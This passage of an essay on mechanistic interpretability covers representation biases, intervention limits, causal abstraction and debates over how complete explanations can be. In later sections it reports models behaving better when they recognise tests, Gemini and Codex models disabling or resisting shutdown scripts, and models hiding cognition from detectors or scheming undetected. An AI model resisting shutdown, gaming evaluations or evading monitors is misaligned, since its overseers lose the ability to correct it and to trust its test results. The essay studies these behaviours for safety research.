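This is good evidence that activity accounting for a small share of the variance can have a large role in a widely used model. An analyst who ranked activity by variance alone would have had little reason to single out this part. The study doesn't test representation bias in the earlier sense, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't compare features with matched roles. Some of the effect also follows from how they defined the J-space, since they chose its directions for their influence on the model's output. That objection applies less to the reasoning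 experiment, although this method could not have found the J-space if it had no effect on outputs.

A small fraction of the SAE features that Gurnee and colleagues examined aligned with the J-space, so the results don't show that SAEs miss it. Most of the rest were low-level features, such as those that track syntax. Someone with only the SAE's dictionary would have trouble knowing which features to pick out. The new method looks only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its developers say that it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

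## What causal interventions can and cannot confirm

Regression finds activity that varies with a feature, but the network's output need not depend on that activity. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it did in one of their trained multilayer perceptrons. For each feature, they took the pattern of last-layer activity that the regression predicts when the feature is present and subtracted the pattern it predicts when the feature is absent. They then added multiples of this *difference vector* to the last-layer activity for every test input, or subtracted them from it, and recorded the network's answers.

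A large enough push along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer on every input without changing any hard answer. Pushing along the hard feature's vector flipped every hard answer and affected the easy answers only when the push was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers also took a much smaller push than flipping the easy ones.

The same is true of the two-unit network. An analyst who ranked features by the smallest push that changes the answer would put the hard feature first, the reverse of the ranking by variance.

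A feature that explained only around 5% of the variance controlled one of the network's two answers. This is good evidence that low variance does not mean a feature is causally irrelevant. But Lampinen and colleagues already knew about both features and were not searching for others.

### Causes that an intervention misses

Interventions are good at ruling out false candidates, but researchers have to propose the candidates first. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether the way researchers do this is biased. If an analyst of the two-unit network picks her candidates with PCA and finds only unit 1, successful tests on unit 1 will not reveal unit 2, however many she runs.

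An intervention can also fail to detect a cause that it does target. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with a standard example from philosophy where Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, so removing one changes nothing. In *causal preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers.

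Both can happen in a network whose output is A OR B. The table shows the output for an input that contains both features. In the middle column, either feature alone produces the full output. In the right-hand column, B is a backup that works only when A is missing, and then at 70% strength.

| Intervention | Either feature is enough | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 0.7 |
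| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who removes one feature at a time will conclude that neither feature matters in the first network, and that A contributes modestly and B contributes nothing in the network with a backup. She has to remove both at once to see that they account for the whole output.

Steering can mislead her in the opposite direction. Switching A on makes the output 1 for every input, so A looks like the whole mechanism. Switching A off would expose the mistake only on inputs that contain B.

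Real systems have backups. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions), later components can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies from input to input. They also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that were preparing a movement. When the researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly recovered afterwards. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently each side could restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

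The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Mueller suggests searching greedily through sets of components, using more varied inputs, and switching on inactive components as well as removing active ones.

Switching components on works well for A OR B, because adding either feature to an input that contains neither changes the output from 0 to 1. Switching them off works better for A AND B, because removing either feature from an input that contains both changes the output, while adding one to an input that contains neither does nothing. Researchers therefore need to test both switching components on and switching them off.

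It isn't clear how often this problem occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were known cases of preemption. Causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect on its own. Missing a few causes might also be acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and that testing one cause at a time would then systematically miss those kinds. This would be a second bias, in addition to the one from variance.

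### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a successful search may leave more than one possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to check exhaustively.

They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of a network's units and connections that might carry out a behaviour. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the units in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

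Some of these circuits are probably not rival explanations. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit, for example, produces what counts as another working circuit. Two separate circuits might also both operate in the full network, like features A and B in the OR example, and a complete account would then include both. Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient, but doesn't test whether the network has another.

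But these points don't remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser circuits still left more than one explanation, and many of the labellings assign different computations to the same units.

Another approach starts with an algorithm and looks for the places where the network carries it out. It draws on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a system to implement a computation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. If τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, then the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

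$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that the translation covers. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. On this view, a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, so it has to hold under interventions as well as in ordinary use.

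One example is a circuit with four input bits. It checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result. For the input 0010, the first pair matches and the last pair doesn't, so the output is 0.

Suppose a researcher thinks certain units in a network hold the result of the first check. She runs the network on 1000, where the first two bits differ, and copies the activity of those units into the run on 0010. Both checks should now fail, in which case the algorithm outputs 1. If the network also outputs 1, the swap has succeeded. This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

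This test is stricter than checking a circuit's answers, because it requires the right answer even for states that no ordinary input would produce. It still didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network, and both scored perfectly, with 159 different ways of mapping the algorithms' steps onto the network's activity.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No trained network had exactly one explanation. In the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

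Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging, since large models do many things at once, but those models have far more units. Méloux and colleagues don't claim their counts apply to language models.

### How complicated may the mapping be?

The answer also depends on how a researcher divides a system into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second four-bit circuit that checks whether the first two bits match and computes the final answer directly from all four bits. It doesn't store whether the last two match, but one can work this out from the two values it does store, because the last two bits match exactly when the first check and the final answer are equal. A reversible relabelling therefore turns this circuit into the earlier one.

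The two circuits differ in what counts as a single intervention. Setting "the last two bits match" in the relabelled circuit requires setting the stored answer to a value that depends on the first check. Someone who counts this as one intervention can say that the circuit makes both checks separately, while someone who doesn't will say that it computes the answer in one step.

Philosophers met a similar problem decades ago. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object can count as running almost any program. One response was to require the mapping to preserve cause and effect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement is not enough for neural networks if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

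They studied *alignment maps*, which are reversible functions that transform a layer's activity before a swap and transform it back afterwards. According to their theorem, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention succeeds. The theorem requires that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
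- every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart;
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The middle two conditions roughly explain why this works. Every input leaves a distinct trace, so a complicated enough map can encode which inputs contributed to a swap. Because every output is reachable from every layer, the map can then turn that combination into a pattern that produces the algorithm's answer, which means the map has done the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

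Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In a small network trained on a task much like the four-bit example, linear maps worked less well for finding the two checks in the third layer than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with a flexible nonlinear map. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

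A further experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each input introduced two people and described one of them giving or saying something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm identifies the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

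An intervention score can therefore be perfect even when the network lacks the ability that the algorithm is supposed to explain. This result undermines searches that allow any mapping, but it doesn't apply to the steering test, which used one fixed vector per feature and no flexible map.

The theorem does not hold if only linear maps are allowed. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But allowing only linear maps assumes that features are linear, so a researcher who relies on this restriction will miss those that aren't, with encryption as the extreme case. Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition in favour of linear maps but can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even these may learn some of the task themselves.

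Allowing somewhat more complicated maps leads to a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Researchers debated the same trade-off for decoders and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it. One sensible precaution is to try the same kind of map on a randomly initialised network, as Korznikov's team did when they compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. If the map also succeeds on the random network, its success on the trained one is weak evidence.

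The best reply seems to be to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names, the maps failed on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to construct it. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow. But the new cases have to differ enough from the training cases, because the same maps did work on unseen sentences when the names were familiar.

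One could also reply that explanations needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a system. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

A complete account of a network doesn't have to be the only possible description, but any alternative has to give the same predictions under every relevant change. Two accounts may agree on every test so far but differ on some other input or intervention, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can look for such a case and test it.

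### What would count as evidence of completeness

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six claims that researchers make about features, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activity contains information about the feature | Some decoder does better than a prediction made without the activity |
| The feature is readable | A stated kind of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
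| Researchers have identified the feature's direction | They recover the direction itself, apart from its sign and scale |
| A reconstruction can replace the activity | The model behaves in the same way after the replacement |
| The network uses the feature | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway |
| The explanation captures the mechanism | It predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to build it |

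The steering test supports the claim that the network uses both features. Even the evidence in the bottom row doesn't establish that an explanation is complete, because an explanation can be right about everything it covers and still omit something. For example, a correct theory of unit 1 in the two-unit network will predict the result of every new intervention on unit 1, even if it leaves out unit 2. To test for completeness, researchers also have to intervene on the parts that their explanation treats as irrelevant.

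A good place to start is the system's behaviour under varied conditions. If a network answers the hard question correctly on new inputs, it must compute the hard feature somewhere, however little variance that feature explains. Behaviour therefore shows which features to look for, even when their internal signals are weak, as long as the conditions separate features that usually occur together.

Researchers can then work back from the outputs. In the network with an easy and a hard answer, the last hidden layer has 64 units, and each answer depends on a score

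$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where h is the layer's activity, w_k contains the readout weights for answer k, and b_k is a constant. Adding a change δ to the activity leaves both scores the same whenever

$$w_1 \cdot \delta = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 \cdot \delta = 0$$

If the two sets of weights point in different directions, 62 of the 64 dimensions satisfy these conditions. The remaining two contain everything in this layer that can affect the answers. Anyone can find these two from the weights alone, without measuring variance or guessing at features, and be sure that none are missing.

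Finding the directions that matter is harder one layer earlier. Each unit in the last hidden layer responds differently to positive and negative totals, so those directions can change from one input to the next. In a language model, even the last layer is difficult. The layer typically has a few thousand dimensions, and the model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so almost every direction affects some output. The researcher then has to decide how large an effect must be to matter, and that threshold can exclude real causes.

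Measuring every component's effect on the final output is also not enough, because an early component can affect a later one that matters to the answer without having much effect on the answer itself. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

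This happened in earlier research on how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The researchers had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller made this feature the new target and searched again, finding features for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. A complete account would need these steps, but repeating the search for every intermediate feature would soon produce a graph too large to understand. Some of the added features may also reflect only the texts in the sample. For example, Mueller's search also found features for numbered citations, which were common in that sample.

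Knowing that a component matters is also different from knowing what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing because it disturbed other circuits downstream, while permanently destroying the region caused only a temporary problem. They recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should change, how, and which should stay the same. Researchers can then test how the components depend on one another and whether the account holds under other conditions, such as in networks trained from different random starts.

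The most demanding test of an explanation is to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. Suppose a researcher studies the A OR B network using only inputs without B and concludes that the output follows A. She predicts that removing A will always give 0. On an input that contains both features, the output stays at 1, so her explanation is incomplete. The predictions should cover removing several components together, switching on components that are normally off, and changing anything that would be irrelevant if the explanation were correct.

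A researcher can test every combination of inputs and interventions in a few minutes for a network that computes A OR B, but only a tiny fraction of them for a large model. One failed prediction is enough to show that an account of a network is incomplete or wrong, but a successful prediction rules out only those missing mechanisms that would have changed the result of that test.

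## How far researchers expect mechanistic understanding to go

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal mechanisms that produce it. Researchers broadly agree that current explanations leave a lot out, but they disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete ones. Some think near-complete *reverse engineering*, which means explaining nearly every mechanism in a network, is a reasonable goal. Others would settle for partial understanding that helps with a specific problem, and a few think explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards is a mistake.

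Most of the researchers' arguments concern cost, scale or usefulness, and only Lampinen and colleagues rely mainly on representation biases. The disagreement continued into 2026, when the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* listed ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six research orientations. The others include studying how mechanisms form during training and getting models to interpret themselves.

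### The case for aiming at everything

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He would "bet strongly" on having a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5–10 years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. That goal is less than complete understanding, since a method could find most problems and still miss many features.

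His optimism comes from recent progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun tracing how features combine into circuits. In separate research, they asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with a "capital" feature to activate "Austin".

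Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million found so far would be about 3% at most. He expects models to have millions of circuits, of which researchers have found only a few by hand. He sees this mainly as a problem of scale and time, and worries that very powerful AI will arrive before interpretability tools are ready.

He doesn't discuss representation biases, but they affect how we should read that 3%. SAEs tend to find frequent features first, so the features found so far are unlikely to be a random sample, and the rest may be harder to find.

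Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the stronger goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), though he accepts that it might be impossible. One reason he gives for pursuing it is that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A scheming model may act just like one that isn't scheming, so behavioural tests alone can't easily tell them apart. He compares this to debugging software, where printing a few values at a time gives a confusing picture, while a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making.

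His other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding. For features, researchers can explain when each one activates, use the explanations to simulate the activity, and check whether the model still performs well when the simulated activity replaces the real activity. For circuits, they can use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation of the circuit implies the swap shouldn't matter.

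He says researchers use weaker tests because every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest ones they can devise. He sees this as room for improvement, and it is also a good indication of how far the field is from complete understanding.

These tests suit the problem of representation bias fairly well, although Gao doesn't mention it. A performance-based test would catch an explanation of the two-unit network that left out the hard feature, provided the feature mattered often enough to affect the average score.

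One reader of Gao's post replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. The reader added that looking up only the part relevant to a question would not help much, because being certain of the answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This seems right if the goal is certainty, but people often act on much weaker evidence. The reader had also become less hopeful that heuristic arguments could give much more robust answers than pragmatic methods do, partly because models can compensate for disabled components.

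Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with explanations that each work on a small region of the data but no single explanation that works everywhere. Together, these explanations could still be complete in the sense used here if their regions covered every possible input. In practice, they would probably miss unusual inputs, which are often the ones people care about.

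### The case for aiming at what is useful

Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to pursue complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they say they stopped because they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.

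They list several obstacles. Networks mix many features across units and layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Researchers have made some progress on training models to be interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

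Instead, Google DeepMind's team recommends choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

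The two-unit network shows why such a simple method can work. If two inputs differ only in the hard feature, their activity patterns are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and subtracting one from the other gives (0, 2), which points in the hard feature's direction. The hard feature's low variance doesn't matter, because the easy feature cancels out. But if the inputs also differ in the easy feature, the difference is (6, 2), and 90% of its squared length comes from the easy feature. The method therefore works well for a researcher who already knows which feature she wants and can hold the others fixed.

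The team's main reasons concern usefulness, cost and scale, not representation biases. The team also suspects that networks contain some understandable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to leave much of the tail unexplained. This is close to accepting that researchers will mostly study the strongest or tidiest features. However, a proxy task starts from behaviour, so it can lead researchers to a weakly represented feature that they would never have found by ranking features by activity.

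One main worry about this approach, raised in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals rewards whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda's team partly answers this by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. In one such exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal that other researchers had to discover.

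The other worry arises when developers act on the signal. A commenter on Gao's post argued that using interpretability to catch bad behaviour gives models an incentive to hide it, which limits how useful partial methods can be. Another said that a model might simply encrypt its thoughts. Full encryption seems unlikely for the reasons discussed earlier. But unlike ordinary training, penalising a model whenever a particular detector fires puts some pressure on it to represent things in a form that the detector misses.

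### The case against explaining from the bottom up

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers are working at the wrong level. They expect patterns across a whole AI model to be more informative than its parts, because large models are complex systems with huge numbers of components and many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists likewise predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain a person without adding up the contribution of each neuron.

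They also argue that compressing a model into an explanation a person can easily grasp is likely to lose unusual cases, which are often where safety problems arise. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, making it at least a billion times smaller. If it captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far simpler. A longer explanation might do better, but any large reduction would still be likely to lose unusual cases.

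This is a good argument against short explanations, but a complete account can be long. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, yet engineers still find and fix faults by consulting the relevant part.

Hendrycks and Hiscott put as much weight on the track record, and describe the returns from interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". For instance, researchers had used saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image behind a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values. DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

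Interpretability research has had some practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for studying image models to find a better model, and that the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These improvements in performance don't show that anyone is close to a complete account of a large model.

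Hendrycks and Hiscott do not give representation biases as a reason either, although their point about unusual cases is related to the weaker representation of rare features. Their preferred alternative, *representation engineering*, may be more exposed to the biases than the methods they criticise. It treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit, and uses them to detect or change characteristics such as honesty. Researchers who look for those patterns with principal component analysis will tend to find the ones with the most variance. This matters less if the aim is to control a known characteristic, which is mostly what Hendrycks and Hiscott use representation engineering for.

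### Why representation biases are a different kind of reason

Lampinen and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, make a different argument from Nanda's team. They consider representational analysis useful, but doubt that it can find every feature unless researchers already know what to look for.

More money or computing power would weaken most objections to complete understanding other than representation bias. Automated researchers might inspect a billion features, and cheaper computation might make larger feature dictionaries practical. But neither would do much to correct a method's systematic bias towards some features, unless researchers also changed what the method is designed to find.

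Lampinen and colleagues suggest characterising a system's behaviour completely, across a wide range of settings, and then working out how representations contribute to it. This makes their practical advice closer to the pragmatic approach than their title suggests. But they still require a complete account, of the system's behaviour instead of its internals, and they acknowledge that a brain or a large model may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to characterise fully.

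### Training networks with sparse weights

Gao's team at OpenAI responds differently, without starting from the variance in activity. The team trains new language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. To explain a behaviour, the researchers look for a small circuit that can produce it on its own. They test the circuit by *mean ablation*, which fixes every unit outside it at its average activity.

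The choice of average affects which units a circuit has to include. Suppose a unit is on for every example of the task under study and nearly always off in other text. Averaging over the task examples would leave the unit on, so the circuit could rely on it without including it. Gao's team averages over the model's entire training data, which would set the unit close to zero, so the circuit would have to include it if the task requires it.

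The resulting circuits are much smaller than earlier ones. A 2022 study of how a language model identifies which of two people in a sentence is the recipient found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Explaining the model's other layers was outside the study's scope. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often fully understand the circuit in a day.

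The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because his team built new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one. The neat results also come from circuits the researchers isolated for particular behaviours, and units and connections picked at random from the same models are generally much harder to interpret. Mean ablation is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, since it tests which units matter but not whether the researchers have correctly described what each one does.

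The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Gao says that such approaches can't themselves scale to the most capable models. His more modest hope is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to interpret a larger model. He also suggests linking a sparse model to an existing model on a narrow range of inputs, so that the sparse model helps explain the existing one.

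Does this avoid representation bias? Choosing a circuit by its effect on performance avoids ranking features by variance. But limiting the number of connections introduces another preference for simple features. A network can copy one input bit to an output with two non-zero weights, one into a hidden unit and one out of it. For the earlier hard feature, which is 1 when an odd number of four bits are 1, let S be the sum of the bits. Four rectified units can then compute it as

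$$S - 2\max(0,S-1) + 2\max(0,S-2) - 2\max(0,S-3)$$

With one hidden layer, this takes 20 weights (not counting constants), 16 into the units and four out of them. If every answer is equally valuable, a network with only 20 spare connections would do better to copy ten bits than to compute one hard feature.

The sparse network might therefore not learn the hard feature. A missing feature is easier to detect than a weakly represented one, because the network gives wrong answers, and an account of the network could still be complete without a feature that the network doesn't compute. The bias would matter again if researchers used the sparse network to explain an ordinary one that had learned the feature. Rare features remain a problem, because a circuit can leave out a mechanism needed for one example in a thousand and still do very well on average.

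### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition works on an existing network. Researchers split its weights into a sum of simpler components, each of which is meant to carry out one mechanism. In a common form, they write a weight matrix W as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

where each component c reads one direction of the incoming activity, v, and writes to one direction of the outgoing activity, u. They train the components to add up to the original weights, and to let the network produce nearly the same output when it uses only a few of them for each input.

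Suppose a layer in the two-unit network receives the two features, each coded as +1 or −1, and multiplies them by 3 and 1. The readout then scales both back to +1 or −1. The layer's weights split into two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing either component changes one output from +1 or −1 to 0, a squared error of 1. The two features therefore count equally by this measure, although their variances differ by a factor of nine. Multiplying a unit's activity by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 would leave this measure unchanged, but would change the result of any method based on variance.

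Another advantage is that the components have to add up to the whole network, so researchers can measure how much of the weights they have left out. But this kind of completeness is limited, because a single component containing all the weights would also add up perfectly and explain nothing. Even with a good decomposition, researchers still have to work out what each component does.

Some biases can return in another form. If the components match the weights only approximately, a penalty on squared error will favour large weights over small ones. Training also averages over inputs, so errors on rare inputs have little effect on the loss. Redundant components are also hard to detect, because removing one of a pair may not change the output. The stochastic version of the method switches off random combinations of the components it classifies as unnecessary, which should help to reveal a redundant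 pair when both are off.

The method also needs a lot of storage and computation. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 5,000 components of this kind would take 10 million numbers, ten times as many as the matrix itself, and training them requires running the network repeatedly with different components switched off. Gao calls the approach a promising alternative to his own. It seems to deal with variance more directly than sparse training does, but it could still miss rare mechanisms.

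### Predicting features from the training process

Researchers might also work out which features to expect before looking inside the network. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training could support interpretability by explaining how mechanisms develop and by making the field's assumptions precise. These include the assumptions that features correspond to directions, that only a few are active at once and that complex computations combine simpler ones.

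The equations for two-layer linear networks give a small example. In the earlier illustration, one output depended on a feature present in 50% of cases and the other on a feature present in 10%, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. Starting from g = 0.001, the equations give

$$g(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{0.001}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

If training stopped at 8τ, the network would have learned the common feature to 86% of its full strength and the rare one to 29%. A researcher could predict this from the training data alone, and would know to look for the weak signal even if it didn't stand out in the activity.

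The linear theory doesn't cover the hard feature, odd-or-even, so a researcher who used the theory to list a nonlinear network's features would omit it. To be useful here, a theory would have to cover nonlinear features in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues mainly want their proposed theory to predict aggregate quantities, and they don't claim it would describe everything. They compare a theory that kept every detail to a map as large as the world. They think their theory would be too low-level to explain by itself what features mean, so they want it to develop alongside interpretability. Such a theory might eventually predict how many features of a given strength a model should contain. Researchers could then estimate how many they had missed, even without knowing which ones.

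### Claims of presence and claims of absence

How much completeness matters depends on what researchers want to claim. They can show that a model has a particular mechanism by finding it and testing it, however much of the model remains unexplained. But to show that a model has no hidden objective, they have to rule out every form such an objective could take.

Developers can often correct a known fault while understanding very little of the model. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to analyse its internal activity.

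The claim that a correction has removed a fault everywhere is also a claim of absence, though. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Sonnet 4.5's 0% score had looked like evidence that misaligned behaviour was absent, but a single intervention cast doubt on it.

Success at finding planted faults is also limited evidence that a model has no faults when a search finds none. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability. This shows that the methods can find that flaw when investigators know there is something to find, but not how often they would miss a flaw that arose naturally and took a different form.

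The chance of missing something sets a limit on what a clean result can establish. Let p be the probability, before any tests, that a model has a hidden objective, and m the probability that the tests would miss it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability that an objective remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}$$

Suppose p is 10%, and each audit has an independent 75% chance of finding a readable objective. The table compares a case in which every possible objective is readable with one in which the method cannot detect 20% of them. The numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a shared blind spot.

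| Clean audits | Everything readable | 20% unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 2.2% |

With the blind spot, even an unlimited number of audits would leave a probability of about 2.2%. Lowering it further requires either methods that fail in different ways or some independent reason to think the unreadable cases are rare. Representation biases can create such a blind spot, because analyses that all favour high-variance activity tend to miss the same features.

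Researchers can sometimes show that a model lacks something without fully understanding the model. For example, they can use the readout weights to show that a direction in the last layer has no effect on any output, without knowing anything about the earlier layers. They can also check that a circuit has no connection to a particular input. These claims are feasible to check because they involve a known set of paths through the network. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder to establish because it covers every path and every situation in which the objective might become active, including ones nobody has thought to test.
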